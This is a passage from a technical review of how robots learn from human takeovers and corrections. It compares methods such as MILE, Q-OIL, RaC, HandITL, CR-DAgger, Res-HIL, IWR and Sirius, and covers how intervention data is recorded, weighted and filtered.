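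To obtain the tolerances, Zhu and colleagues ask the operator to rate each takeover afterward on a four-point scale. A 1 means the policy had made only a minor mistake, and a 4 means the car had already crashed or could no longer be saved. A network learns the cost function from the resulting comparisons. It also trains on operator actions with added random noise, for which the cost should equal the size of the noise. The policy then copies the operator wherever operator actions exist and learns to choose low-cost actions in every recorded state, including those just before a takeover.

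On a simulated highway with human operators, the resulting policy crashed or left the road in 34% of runs, compared with 85% for HG-DAgger. The rates were 24% and 36% at a roundabout, and 40% and 45% at an intersection, where both methods completed about the same share of turns. Expert Intervention Learning, which treats driving without a takeover as good, failed in every highway run. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to that assumption, because when a takeover is late, some of the driving treated as good already contains the mistake. Their own method needs accurate ratings. When they replaced the operator's ratings with the tolerance they had told the operator to aim for, the highway failure rate rose from 34% to 58%.

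Policies trained on data with later takeovers earned lower average reward in an experiment by Zhu and colleagues, even though late takeovers show a policy more serious trouble. They trained HG-DAgger on equally large datasets with different delays, using a simulated walking humanoid and a programmed expert. The average reward was 4,165 with short delays, 3,714 with average delays and 3,343 with long ones. Their own method reached 3,863 on the long-delay data, recovering a little over half of the reward lost to long delays, although the standard deviation of these scores is around 300.

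### What the absence of a takeover implies

In *MILE*, Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025) try to learn from every moment in which the operator stays passive. In their model, the operator has to decide whether to take over before seeing the robot's next action. The operator therefore predicts that action, compares it with what they would do, and takes over if their own action is enough of an improvement to justify the effort. For example, most people would step in if an arm were moving quickly toward a glass jar at the edge of a counter, but they might not bother if the jar were plastic.

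For a person who would choose action a in state s, the probability of a takeover is

P(takeover | s, a) = Φ(Q(s, a) − Q̄(s) − e),

where Q(s, a) is the value of the person's action, Q̄(s) is the average value of the actions the person expects from the robot, e is the effort of intervening, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the person's action is better by 2 and e = 1, the probability is Φ(1) ≈ 0.84. If the two are equally good, it is Φ(−1) ≈ 0.16. Raising e to 3 brings the first case down to 0.16 as well.

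An operator who doesn't intervene probably expects the robot to act about as well as they would, or at least not badly enough to justify the effort of taking over. Their inaction is fairly strong evidence that the policy is doing well if intervening takes one touch, but weak evidence if it means putting on a headset and lining up two controllers.

The learner doesn't know the values or the person's expectations. Korkmaz and Bıyık assume that people choose an action with probability proportional to exp(Q), which lets them replace differences in value with differences in log probability under the policy. They train the policy together with a second network that models what the person expects the robot to do. Half of the training loss measures how well the networks predict whether the person intervened at each time step, and the other half measures how well the policy predicts the person's actions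 during takeovers.

In four simulated tasks, MILE matched or beat five other methods after 15 supervised episodes. The simulated operator followed the same intervention model that the learner assumed, so the result shows that the method works when that model is right. Reaction delay can make the model wrong. MILE treats each of the 40 steps between a visible fault and the takeover as a sign that the policy was performing acceptably, because the operator has not yet intervened.

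### How people intervene in practice

In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) studied when real people take over from a robot. Eight participants with experience operating robots each supervised a simulated arm on three tasks while it learned by reinforcement learning. They watched two camera views and took over with a 3D mouse. The study recorded about 200,000 steps, roughly 40,000 of them under human control. For comparison, the researchers trained a separate reference policy for each task, along with a value function V*(s).

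People tended to take over after progress had stalled or reversed, as measured by the change in value over the preceding steps, V*(s_t) − V*(s_{t−k}). By the reference policy's estimates, the robot's action just before a takeover was about as good as its actions at other times, which suggests that people were not reacting to single bad actions.

The protocol may have produced some of this pattern, because the participants' role was to intervene when the robot was failing or not making enough progress. Progress is also only a modest predictor. Teegavarapu and colleagues fitted a model that predicts an intervention when progress over the last nine steps falls below a threshold. On held-out data, it predicted 61% of interventions, and 17.5% of its predictions were correct. A model based on the quality of the current action predicted 45% of interventions, and 11% of its predictions were correct.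 The fitted progress threshold is negative, so the model predicts an intervention only when the estimated value has fallen by more than 0.158 over the nine steps, which describes a robot that is losing progress more than one that has stalled.

The corrections were often poor by the same measure. Depending on the participant, the human's action had a higher estimated value than the robot's in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections. The average action during a takeover implied 3.16 times as many steps to the goal as the best action, compared with 1.91 times for ordinary human demonstrations. In 30% of takeovers, the robot ended up further from the goal than it started.

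These figures probably understate how well the participants did. The reference policy's value function may underrate good approaches that differ from the policy's own, such as grasping an object from the left when the policy grasps it from the right. A deliberate retreat before another attempt also counts as negative progress.

Teegavarapu and colleagues conclude that a robot should treat corrections as hints about where to explore. Their method, Q-OIL, adds a small bonus b to the reward for every step under human control. An ordinary value function would pass this bonus back to earlier steps. Suppose b = 0.025, the robot discounts future reward by 1% per step, and a person is about to take over for 20 steps. The step before the takeover then gets a credit of about 0.45, nearly half the reward of 1 for completing the task, so the mistake that caused the takeover looks valuable. Q-OIL avoids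 this by training two value functions toward different targets:

- Task value: r + γ · Q_task(s′, a′)
- Optimistic value: r + b + γ · Q_task(s′, a′)

Here r is the task reward, γ is the discount factor, and s′ and a′ are the next state and action. The policy learns from the optimistic value. Both targets use the task value of the next state and action, so the bonus does not spread beyond the human-controlled steps, and it appears less often in the data as takeovers become rarer. In simulation, a version with a single value function got worse as the bonus grew, while Q-OIL's success stayed stable over a fifty-fold range of bonuses.

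On a real two-armed robot, Q-OIL adjusted the actions of a pretrained VLA. The robot put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack in 50% of 30 attempts and poured coffee beans from a test tube into a beaker in 70% of 10 attempts. A baseline without the bonus succeeded in 0% and 30% of attempts, respectively. People also controlled a smaller share of the training steps with Q-OIL, 18% instead of 25% for the bottle and 11% instead of 24% for the beans.

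Imperfect corrections can still improve a policy more than additional demonstrations. On six real-robot tasks in *I3L*, the first policies succeeded in 19% of trials on average. Adding 100 demonstrations per task raised this to 63%, and adding 100 rollouts with human corrections raised it to 95%.

Ai and colleagues also compared three operators, two with experience and one without, on the task of hanging a mug on a rack. All three started with the same policy and were told to step in when failure seemed likely. Each recorded three rounds of 25 episodes and retrained a separate copy of the policy. In the first round, the operators controlled 16.1%, 34.6% and 16.4% of the time steps. Over all three rounds, the shares were 11.8%, 19.9% and 14.7%. If the rounds were about equally long, the operators averaged roughly 10%, 13% and 14% in the last two, so the second operator, who had intervened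 about twice as much as the others in the first round, ended up close to them.

A lower intervention rate does not show whose corrections improved the policy more. Ai and colleagues do not report separate success rates for the three final policies, and they excluded failed attempts from the data. With three operators and one task, it is also hard to distinguish the effects of an operator's habits from chance.

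### Return, correct, stop

Most of these studies leave operators free to decide what to do once they have control. *RaC* prescribes a fixed sequence. The operator takes over when failure seems imminent, and then has to:

1. Return the robot to a familiar state, similar to one that the demonstrations passed through earlier.
2. Complete the current subtask from there.
3. End the episode.

If a hanger misses the collar of a shirt, for example, the operator backs it away to a position above the shirt and then inserts it again. A heat map over the camera image shows where the grippers spent their time in the demonstrations, so the operator can see which positions are familiar.

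The argument for returning first is that backing away is easier to learn than inserting a hanger, because the robot can start again from many positions but only a narrow range counts as a successful insertion. Once the robot is back in a familiar state, the policy can also use what it learned from the demonstrations. These demonstrations rarely show a retreat; in a sample of the large public dataset DROID, only 3.7% of episodes contained one.

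A policy that can back away can try again. If each attempt independently succeeds 60% of the time and the robot can undo every failure, the chance of success within three attempts is 1 − 0.4³ ≈ 94%. Retrying doesn't help a policy that misses the collar for the same reason every time.

Ending the episode after a correction excludes data on later subtasks that start from states the operator helped produce. The policy might reach those subtasks in quite different states on its own. Ending there also leaves more of the budget for the early subtasks, which have to work before the later ones matter. In a simulated assembly task, with the same amount of data, stopping after the correction gave better results than letting the policy continue.

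With 5 hours of data, the *RaC* policy hung up a shirt in 78.3% of 60 trials. ALOHA Unleashed, an earlier system from another lab, reached 75% on a similar task with about 89 hours of demonstrations. The robots, policies and test conditions differ, so the protocol may not explain the whole gap. A comparison on the same robot is a better guide to the protocol's effect, and there RaC was at least twice as data-efficient as full demonstrations. It also did better than HG-DAgger-style corrections, in which operators seldom backed up unprompted.

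RaC and TimelyDAgger disagree about what a good correction looks like. RaC requires every correction to start with a reversal, whereas TimelyDAgger interprets an initial reversal as a sign that the takeover came late. If an operator followed the RaC protocol with TimelyDAgger's gate, the threshold would keep falling and the gate would request help earlier and earlier. Neither study tests the other's assumption. Recording the reversal is probably a waste if the next policy will no longer make the mistake, but on a long task some mistakes are likely to remain, and the robot needs to be able to back out of them.

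## Full takeover, blended control and residual corrections

RaC's operators take full control to back the robot out of trouble. When the policy is only slightly off, an operator can instead leave it running and nudge it. Suppose a robot is about to slide its fingers under a book. The policy would lower them to a height of 12 mm, and the operator thinks 8 mm would be right. If π(o_t) is the policy's action and h_t is the operator's, the correction can reach the robot in three ways:

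- Full takeover: a_t = h_t. The fingers go to 8 mm.
- Blended control: a_t = (1 − β) · π(o_t) + β · h_t, where the weight β lies between 0 and 1. With β = 0.5, the fingers go to 10 mm.
- Residual correction: a_t = π(o_t) + δ_t, where δ_t is a small adjustment. An adjustment of −4 mm takes the fingers to 8 mm.

A takeover produces a simple training label, the operator's 8 mm. The policy no longer affects the motion, so the record includes its proposal only if the policy keeps predicting in the background, as in AutoIntervene, and the system saves the predictions. During a residual correction, the policy still drives the motion, and the operator can see where it is heading. The system can store the −4 mm correction as a label for a separate network that adjusts the policy, or the resulting 8 mm as a label for the policy itself.

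The right label for blended control depends on what the operator does. Suppose the policy commands a finger height of 12 mm, the correct height is 8 mm, and the operator's command has weight β = 0.5. If the operator requests 8 mm, the fingers stop at 10 mm, and a policy trained to copy that executed action perfectly removes only half of its error. If the operator keeps requesting 8 mm, each round of training on executed actions multiplies the error by 1 − β, so it falls from 4 mm to 2 mm and then to 1 mm. But an operator who sees the fingers stop too high will probably push further. A command of 4 mm brings the blend to 8 mm, so the executed action is the right label and the operator's command is too low.

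*RoboCopilot* (Wu, Shentu and colleagues, 2025) used blended control in simulation, with a trained network as the expert. Whenever the expert's action differed from the policy's by more than a threshold, the robot executed a blend of the two. The training algorithm stored the expert's own action, which is the natural label because the network outputs its best action for the current state and doesn't compensate for the blending. *Hand-in-the-Loop* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used human operators and stored the executed action instead.

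A system can also collect one kind of correction and train on another. In *Res-HIL* (Iavorskaia, Dietz and colleagues, 2026), the operator takes over completely, but the system subtracts the action the original policy would have taken from the operator's action and uses the difference, h_t − π(o_t), as the label. In the book example, the operator moves the fingers to 8 mm when the policy would have chosen 12 mm, so the system records −4 mm.

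### When control changes hands

At the moment of a takeover, the operator's device and the robot are usually in different poses. If the device sends absolute positions, the robot immediately moves to match it. The problem is worse with robot hands. A robot may be gripping a drill while the operator's hand is open and relaxed in a motion-tracking glove. When the operator takes over, the robot's fingers open to match the glove and the drill falls. Li and colleagues call this a gesture jump. The two-second transition in *I3L* reduces such jumps but delays the correction.

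RoboCopilot avoids the mismatch mechanically, with leader arms that follow the robot, as in AutoIntervene. Motors in their joints keep these approximate copies of the robot's arms in the robot's pose until the operator takes over. During the takeover, the robot follows the leader arms, and the motors pass a scaled-down version of the robot's contact forces back to the operator:

- Robot torque = K_p(θ_L − θ_R) + K_d(θ̇_L − θ̇_R)
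- Leader torque = αK_p(θ_R − θ_L) + bK_d(θ̇_R − θ̇_L)

Here θ_L and θ_R are the joint angles of the leader and the robot, dots mark their velocities, and K_p and K_d set how strongly the motors respond. The factors α and b reduce what the operator feels. The motors hold the leader arms stiffly in the robot's pose while the policy is in control and loosen during a takeover so that the operator can move the arms easily.

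On a real robot that transports industrial parts, Wu and colleagues started with 10 demonstrations and a success rate of 33.3%. Ten more demonstrations raised this to 58.3%. Ten rollouts with corrections raised it to 75.0%, and a policy trained from scratch on the same data reached 91.7%. These percentages correspond to 4, 7, 9 and 11 successes in 12 attempts, so the test was probably small. The test also compares corrections with demonstrations and does not show how much the synchronized leader arms contributed.

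A motorized copy becomes impractical for a robot hand with many joints. Li and colleagues worked with two arms and two hands that have 56 joints in total, 21 of them in each hand. Their method, HandITL, uses the operator's movement since the start of the takeover instead of the operator's absolute pose. Let v(q) be the vector from the robot's wrist to a fingertip when its joints are in configuration q, and let u be the same vector for the operator's hand, scaled to the robot's size. At each step, an optimizer looks for a robot configuration q_t such that

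v(q_t) − v(q_0) ≈ u_t − u_0,

where 0 marks the start of the takeover. If the operator has not moved, both sides are zero and the robot's grip stays as it was. Further terms in the optimization close the thumb and a finger properly when the operator pinches, keep the fingers from colliding and discourage sudden joint movements.

The arms work differently. In HandITL's copilot mode, which leaves the policy as the main controller, the system measures how fast the operator's wrist is moving, smooths the measurement and adds a small displacement to the policy's target position p:

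p_target = p_policy + gain × wrist velocity × Δt.

When the operator's wrist stops, the added displacement fades to zero, so they don't have to return to a neutral position to cancel the correction. HandITL also has a full takeover mode for larger recoveries.

### What HandITL achieved

Li and colleagues measured how much the hand command changed at takeover. With a bread clip, switching directly to the glove's pose changed the command by 0.0438 on average, while HandITL changed it by 0.000068, a 99.8% reduction. With a drill, where the operator's hand was closed and the mismatch was smaller, the reduction was about 99%. Direct switching often made the robot drop the tool or release the drill's trigger. With HandITL, the robot kept its grip in nearly every attempt, and the one failure with the bread clip came from the operator's actions after the handover.

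Li and colleagues separately tested how well operators could control the robot after takeover, with two operators already in control at the start of each trial. Picking and placing small parts took 42.8 seconds on average with HandITL and 52.9 seconds with ordinary glove control. Over 10 trials, the operators had to retry a grasp once with HandITL and eight times with ordinary control. A simpler way to avoid a jump is to add changes in the glove's joint commands to the robot's current joint angles. This took 56.7 seconds and nine retries, because errors accumulated and the thumb and fingers no longer met properly.

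Operators pulled the drill's trigger in 8 of 10 trials with HandITL, compared with 10 of 10 with ordinary glove control. They could not feel the trigger, and HandITL's finger motions differ slightly from the ones they were used to. With relative control in general, the robot's fingers no longer sit exactly where the operator's do, which matters most when one finger has to press a small button.

Li and colleagues then took a VLA they had fine-tuned on 20 hours of demonstrations and continued training it on those demonstrations plus one hour of either HandITL corrections or new demonstrations. On three long tasks, including taking an assembly apart with an electric drill, the policies trained with corrections scored 19% higher on average than those trained with new demonstrations. The score measures how many subtasks the robot completed.

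Policies trained on the copilot data generally performed better than those trained on the full-takeover data. Li and colleagues suggest that copilot corrections stay closer to what the policy would do on its own, so the policy can learn from them without much disruption. However, they evaluated each policy over only 10 rollouts. The operator also decided when to correct in both modes, so the two sets of recordings may contain different mistakes.

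### Giving control back

Returning control can also cause a jump, because a policy that predicts chunks may start its next chunk with a motion that does not continue the operator's. *Pixel-UMI* (Liu, Tao and colleagues, 2026) deals with this on a wheeled two-armed robot whose policy predicts 50 actions, or one second of motion, at a time. The operator moves the robot's grippers relative to their current poses, so the takeover itself begins without a jump. A controller works out the remaining joint positions and uses the policy's predictions to choose the body posture, so the operator only has to correct the grippers.

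When the correction ends, the system gives the policy the operator's last few actions as the fixed beginning of its next chunk. The policy then generates the rest of the chunk by denoising, with the constraint that it must fit the fixed actions. The number of fixed actions depends on how long a prediction takes. If it takes 0.1 seconds, for example, the robot executes five actions in that time, and the policy's new actions begin after those five. This technique, called real-time chunking, also smooths the transitions between ordinary chunks.

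Liu and colleagues first trained the policy on recordings of people doing the tasks with handheld grippers, which captured positions but no forces. This first policy averaged 6.8% task progress on folding a cardboard box and putting a jacket on a hanger. Two rounds of corrections, each adding 60 successful corrected rollouts per task, raised progress to 50.7% and then to 79.8%. The experiments do not compare the smooth return with an abrupt one, so its effect on the next policy is unknown.

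### Corrections by touch

Handheld demonstrations do not record force, which is part of why boxes and jackets are difficult. A robot pressing a flap against a table can push harder without moving any further, so a recording of positions looks the same whether the robot presses hard or barely touches the flap. *Compliant Residual DAgger* (Xu, Hou and colleagues, 2025) was designed for such tasks and records the force of a correction as well as its direction.

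The method, CR-DAgger, relies on compliance control, which makes the robot yield to outside forces as if a spring connected it to its target position. The policy keeps moving the target, and the operator pushes the robot away from it. In the simplest model, a steady push of force F moves the robot by

δ = F / K,

where K is the stiffness of the spring. If K is 500 newtons per meter, a push of 5 newtons (about the weight of half a liter of water) shifts the robot by 1 cm. The operator feels the policy's pull throughout, and when the operator stops pushing, the robot returns to the policy's target. Setting K to zero removes the policy's influence and turns the correction into a full takeover.

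CR-DAgger leaves the original policy unchanged and trains a residual policy, a second network whose output the robot adds to the original policy's action. The residual policy also receives force measurements, which the original policy lacks, and predicts a change in position and a force to apply. The compliance controller then carries out both.

Xu and colleagues report that this raised the original policies' success rate by 64% on four tasks: flipping up a book, fitting a belt around two pulleys, routing a cable and inserting a gear. The 64% is probably in percentage points, as the gains for individual tasks are. Success rose from 40% to 100% on the book task and from 20% to 70% on the belt task. The original book policy often positioned its fingers too high above the book or aimed for the gap between two books, and sometimes let go before the book stood firmly. The original belt policy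 mostly failed by getting the height wrong at one of the pulleys.

Xu and colleagues varied how people gave corrections and how the policy learned from them to find out which part of the method mattered. With the same force-aware residual policy, training on gentle pushes instead of takeovers raised the success rate by 45 percentage points on the book task and 30 on the belt task. The comparison is close because the takeovers used the same interface with the stiffness set to zero. Policies trained on takeovers sometimes made large, jerky movements, such as pulling the fingers back too early or yanking the belt. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the abrupt change when the operator takes control.

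They also compared the residual policy with retraining and fine-tuning the original one. The table gives the change in success rate from the original policy, in percentage points. The figures for retraining and fine-tuning are averages over all the ways of collecting corrections, while the last row uses gentle pushes only.

| Update | Book flipping | Belt assembly |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain from scratch on old data and corrections | −1.7 | +5 |
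| Fine-tune on corrections only | −30 | −15 |
| Force-aware residual policy | +60 | +50 |

Retraining produced stable motions but hardly changed the policy, because the original demonstrations far outnumbered the corrections. In RoboCopilot, where corrected rollouts made up half of the data, retraining from scratch worked best. Fine-tuning made the robot's motions noisy and soon led it into unfamiliar states, but it used only corrections. Li and colleagues got better policies by fine-tuning on a mix of corrections and old demonstrations, so the poor result was probably due more to the missing demonstrations than to fine-tuning itself.

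The residual policy is also the only one of the three in the table that uses force, an advantage unrelated to being residual. On the book task, the best method without force reached 55%, 45 points behind the residual policy. A residual policy without force got through the earlier stages in 70% of attempts but completed the task in only 35%, slightly fewer than the original policy, because it did not press the book firmly enough against the shelf. On the belt task, the best method without force reached 50%. The residual design has the benefit of allowing a new sensor to be added without retraining the original policy, but most of the gain on the book task seems to come from the sensor.

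Xu and colleagues also chose, for each task, whether the residual policy received the original policy's action as an input. On the book task, including it gave 100% and leaving it out gave 75%. On the belt task, including it gave 25% and leaving it out gave 70%. Someone applying the method to a new task would not know in advance which version to use, and on the belt task the wrong choice would have removed nearly all the improvement.

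More frequent updates did not help either. In one test, people collected 50 corrected episodes while only the original book policy was running, and the residual policy trained on all of them at once. In another, the residual policy trained on 20 episodes, then ran on the robot while people collected 10 more, and so on up to 50. The policy trained all at once always succeeded, while the one trained in rounds always failed, and its operator had to make larger and larger corrections as the rounds went on. DAgger's theory would suggest the opposite result, since the later corrections came from states the updated policy visits. This result comes from one task. Pixel-UMI improved in both of its rounds, but there the team retrained the whole policy on all the data each time.

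Sampling four times as often from the moments just after a correction began also helped training. These moments show when to react and in which direction. The success rate fell when the moments before the correction were also sampled more often, because the residual policy then learned more from the mistake itself.

### Residual policies that learn by trial and error

Residual learning from human corrections predates CR-DAgger. TRANSIC, a 2024 method, used it to adapt policies from simulation to a real robot, where friction, camera images and motor behavior all differ somewhat. *TRANSIC Demolishes Competition*, a web reprint of part of the paper, reports a success rate of 81% for TRANSIC and 45% for the best alternative, IWR, which retrains the policy itself and gives extra weight to human interventions. In tests that isolated one difference between simulation and reality at a time, IWR averaged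 18%, and training on new corrections sometimes made it worse.

TRANSIC also made better use of additional corrections than IWR did. According to *When Robot Shows Human-Like Recovery and Safety Behaviors*, increasing the corrections from 25% to 75% of the full dataset improved average success rate by a relative 42% for TRANSIC and 23% for IWR. A residual policy suits transfer from simulation to real hardware well, because a policy trained in simulation often has the right sequence of motions and needs a fairly consistent adjustment.

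Res-HIL adds reinforcement learning, so the residual policy can improve on the operator's corrections through trial and error. The original policy learns from 20 demonstrations and then stays fixed. An untrained residual network would add random movements to the original policy's actions, which is enough to ruin precise work. Iavorskaia and colleagues therefore start the weights of the network's last layer at zero, so the network initially adds nothing and the robot behaves exactly like the original policy.

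The residual policy then learns by minimizing

L = −Q(o, π(o) + δ) + λ₁‖δ‖² + λ₂‖δ − (h − π(o))‖²,

averaged over recorded steps. The first term favors adjustments that lead to a high estimated value Q, and the second penalizes large ones. The third applies only to demonstrations and takeovers, and pulls the adjustment toward the difference between the human's action and the original policy's.

Takeovers also affect the reward. The robot gets 10 for success and −2 for failure, and the three steps before a takeover get penalties of 0.05, 0.03 and 0.018, with the largest penalty closest to the takeover. Only the first two takeovers in an episode are penalized, so the penalties total less than 0.2 per episode, which is small next to the reward for success. They still give the learner an early sign that something was going wrong.

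The table gives success rates on a real robot arm. Each test used 50 starting positions, and each online method had three training runs. Online training took 20 minutes for the easy peg and 45 minutes for the other tasks.

| Task | Original policy, 20 demonstrations | Policy from 100 demonstrations | HIL-SERL | Res-HIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peg insertion, easy | 36% | 84% | 100% | 100% |
| Peg insertion, hard | 28% | 60% | 94% | 96% |
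| Lid insertion | 44% | 80% | 84% | 100% |
| Cable, two cameras | 46% | 80% | 0% | 88% |
| Cable, three cameras | 70% | 92% | 0% | 100% |

Collecting 100 demonstrations took 30 to 60 minutes depending on the task, so the 80 extra ones took about 24 to 48 minutes. Online training took a similar amount of time, but the operator spent much of it watching rather than controlling the robot. HIL-SERL, which trains the whole policy, performed comparably on the three insertion tasks but learned neither cable task.

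Iavorskaia and colleagues also tested a plain residual method with human takeovers but without the zero start, the takeover penalties or the term that copies the human. It reached 24% on the easy peg and 0% on both cable tasks, well below the policy it was supposed to improve. An existing residual method with no human help started from the policies trained on 100 demonstrations and ended at 4% or less on every task. These baselines are weak, so Res-HIL's lead over them is little evidence of how it would compare with CR-DAgger or TRANSIC. The results do show that adding a residual to a working policy can leave it almost unable to do the task.

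Removing one part at a time gave clearer results on the easy peg. Without the zero start, the policy still reached 100% but took 16 minutes instead of 8. Without the takeover penalties, it reached 92% after 30 minutes, and without the copying term, only 20%. Most of the benefit therefore comes from training the residual policy to copy the operator's actions, and much less comes from the zero start.

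FlowDAgger also keeps the original policy fixed, but trains a small network to choose the random noise from which the policy generates its actions.

### Steering and language

Some systems let the operator correct the robot without specifying a complete motion. RoboPrompt (2026) lets the operator steer the policy, and OopsieRecover (2026) combines language with takeover. Such input is quicker to give than 14 joint values, but harder to turn into a label. A spoken "a bit further left" contains no joint angles, so the robot needs a policy that can already carry out the instruction. The system can then record the resulting actions. If the policy can't carry out the instruction, somebody has to demonstrate the motion, which is a good reason to keep takeover available alongside language.

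### When a small adjustment is enough

The obvious rule is to use small adjustments when the policy is nearly right and a full takeover when its plan is wrong. One reason is that a compliant robot resists larger corrections more strongly. With the stiffness of 500 newtons per meter used above, shifting the robot by 1 cm takes 5 newtons, but holding it 10 cm from the policy's target takes 50, about the weight of a 5 kg bag. In HandITL's copilot mode, the adjustment to the arm fades when the operator's wrist stops moving, so a policy that was reaching for the wrong part resumes reaching for it. Blended control has a worse problem when the two plans conflict. If the policy steers left around an obstacle and the operator steers right, an equal blend sends the robot straight into it.

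Most of the failures that residual policies fixed were small position errors, such as fingers slightly too high or a belt beside its slot. The lid task shows the value of keeping a good plan. The robot has to insert one edge first and then the other. HIL-SERL often learned to push the lid straight through the opening instead, which was faster but could damage the parts. Its success rate was 84% with those attempts counted as failures, and would have been 100% with them counted as successes. Res-HIL, which adjusts a policy that learned the correct order from demonstrations, reached 100% under the stricter count but took about three times as long per insertion.

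A policy's success rate is a poor guide to whether it is nearly right, however. Xu and colleagues recommend starting residual corrections once the original policy succeeds in at least 10% to 20% of attempts. The belt policy barely met this low threshold, and the first policy in Pixel-UMI made even less progress on its two tasks. On a long task, one small early error can prevent every later step. Liu and colleagues found that each round of corrections got the robot through more stages, so the next round could address later mistakes. Conversely, a policy that succeeds 90% of the time may fail in the other 10% because it picks up the wrong object, which a one-centimeter correction would not fix.

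A small adjustment can sometimes correct even a wrong target. The book policy wrongly aimed for the gap between two books, but the right target was close by, and the residual policy still reached 100%. The distance between what the policy does and what it should do seems to matter more than whether the error counts as a bad plan.

The evidence that wrong plans need a takeover is weaker. Li and colleagues compare their two modes over whole tasks and do not separate slight errors from wrong plans. The takeovers in CR-DAgger did worse on tasks where small adjustments were enough. Res-HIL also shows that an operator can take over fully and still train a residual policy. If the original plan is wrong, though, the residual has to cancel the policy's action before it can add the right one, and Res-HIL's training objective penalizes large adjustments. In that case, retraining the original policy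 on the takeover is probably more promising.

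## Filtering, weighting and relabeling the recorded data

However a correction reaches the robot, it fills only part of the recording, and the team has to decide what to do with the rest. Suppose a robot is pushing a memory stick into a slot on a circuit board, and the rollout lasts 400 steps:

- Steps 1–240 are ordinary policy steps. The policy picks up the stick and carries it to the slot.
- Steps 241–260 are the pre-intervention segment. The stick catches on the edge of the slot and the policy keeps pushing.
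- Steps 261–340 are operator steps. The operator backs the stick off, lines it up and presses it in.
- Steps 341–400 are resumed policy steps. The policy opens the gripper and moves the arm away.

The ordinary steps are probably acceptable, since a person was watching and did not intervene, but they may still contain errors. For example, the policy might have gripped the stick at a slight angle at step 100, and the operator might not have noticed until it jammed. The mistake is most likely in the pre-intervention segment, but the recording doesn't mark where it began. The operator steps show a way to recover, though not always a good one, as Teegavarapu and colleagues found. The resumed steps began in a state that the operator had set up, so they show that the policy can release a stick that is already in the slot, but not whether it can insert one.

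### What the log has to record

To separate these segments later, the team needs to record, at every step, the time, the observation, the action the policy proposed, the action the robot executed, and who was in control. For each rollout, it also needs the outcome, the instruction the robot was following, and the policy version. Real attempts require time, equipment, energy and often human effort, as Gao and colleagues point out, so a missing field can be hard to replace.

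The policy's proposed action and the executed action are identical during ordinary policy control but differ during a takeover. The difference shows what the operator changed, so both are worth storing. A team that has not stored the proposed action can run the old policy again on the recorded images, but this requires the old weights, and a policy that generates actions from random noise may propose a different action the second time. With blended control, the executed action can differ from both the policy's proposal and the operator's command, so the log needs all three.

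The outcome of an attempt is useful only alongside a record of who was in control. Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2022), in *Robot Learning on the Job*, tested a system called Sirius in which the operator rescued every failing attempt, so the human and robot together succeeded 100% of the time. The recorded successes included attempts that the policy would have failed alone. Failed rollouts are also worth storing because parts of them may show good behavior, although some teams exclude them from training.

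### From operator steps only to class weights

The simplest rule adds only the operator's steps to the demonstrations, as HG-DAgger and the laundry robot at Midea do. This avoids copying the policy's mistakes, but it discards most of the recording. In *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation*, Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2020) argue that the corrections cover the places where the old policy went wrong, so if retraining changes the policy's behavior elsewhere, the new policy may go wrong where nobody has corrected it. Training on the old policy's own steps as well keeps the new policy close to the old one, so it still reaches the states that the corrections cover.

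Intervention Weighted Regression (IWR) puts operator steps and policy steps in separate pools and draws half of each training batch from each pool. With 8,000 policy steps and 500 operator steps, each operator step appears 16 times as often as each policy step. IWR emphasizes operator steps because operators tend to step in at bottlenecks, such as aligning a peg with a hole, where only a narrow range of actions works.

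Mandlekar and colleagues tested IWR on a simulated arm that operators controlled remotely by moving a smartphone. Training started with 30 demonstrations, followed by three rounds of interventions. In a task where the arm threads a rod through a ring, the first policy succeeded in 58.0% of attempts. The final success rate was 87.3% with IWR, 75.3% with HG-DAgger, and 74.7% when training drew from all the data without balancing the pools. Replacing the interventions with the same amount of human data from full demonstrations gave 76.7%. On a coffee-machine task with three operators, IWR reached 87.5% and HG-DAgger 69.6%. IWR still reached 85.6% when it trained on the recordings collected with HG-DAgger, so better recordings do not explain the gap. These results are dated, and the policies were small networks that received exact object positions instead of camera images.

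IWR also copies the pre-intervention segment, since those steps sit in the policy pool. Sirius removes them. It sorts the data into four classes and gives each step in class c the weight

w(c) = P*(c) / P(c),

where P(c) is the share of the class in the recorded data and P*(c) is its intended share in training. Operator steps get half of the training (P* = 1/2) and pre-intervention steps get none. Demonstrations keep the share they have in the data, and the remaining policy steps, including resumed ones, make up the difference.

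Suppose that 600 of the 8,000 policy steps come from pre-intervention segments (40 takeovers with 15 steps each) and that the team also has 1,500 demonstration steps. The table shows the share of training each class would get. For IWR, the demonstrations and policy steps share a pool, as in Liu and colleagues' description of the method.

| Class | Steps | Operator steps and demonstrations only | IWR | Sirius | Weight in Sirius |
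|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 1,500 | 75% | 8% | 15% | 1 |
| Ordinary and resumed policy steps | 7,400 | 0% | 39% | 35% | 0.47 |
| Pre-intervention steps | 600 | 0% | 3% | 0% | 0 |
| Operator steps | 500 | 25% | 50% | 50% | 10 |

Liu and colleagues compared Sirius with earlier methods on two simulated tasks and two real ones, inserting gears and packing coffee pods. They report success rates 8% higher in simulation and 27% higher on real hardware than the best earlier methods. The real tests used one operator, one training run per method and 32 trials each.

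They then removed the special treatment of one class at a time on the two simulated tasks. Success fell when they stopped emphasizing operator steps, when they stopped protecting the demonstrations' share, and when they treated pre-intervention steps like any other policy steps. They also varied the share of operator steps, and success peaked at 50%. The policy did worse at the highest share they tested, where the training data contained only demonstrations and operator steps. This supports the argument for keeping some of the policy's own steps.

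When storage is limited, Sirius also deletes the rollouts with the fewest interventions first. With a limit of 500 rollouts, this kept about 15% of the data on one simulated task and 30% on the other. The resulting policies did at least as well as policies trained on all the data, and training reached 90% success in half the time. Deleting the oldest, newest or randomly selected rollouts instead produced worse policies than keeping all the data.

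The weights need adjusting when demonstrations make up more than half of the data. Their share and the half assigned to the operator's steps then add up to more than 100%, which would leave a negative share for the policy steps. A team with thousands of hours of demonstrations and a few days of rollouts would have this problem.

### Mistakes among the steps labeled good

Sirius removes a fixed window of 15 steps before each takeover. Liu and colleagues chose this length because their operator took about two seconds to react, and the robot executed roughly 15 actions in that time. On a robot that executes 50 actions per second, a two-second window would cover 100 steps.

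Even a window that suits the average delay will be too short or too long for many takeovers. If the human reacts slowly, the earliest faulty steps fall outside the window and still count as ordinary policy steps, so the next policy learns to copy them. The window mostly removes good steps when the human reacts very quickly.

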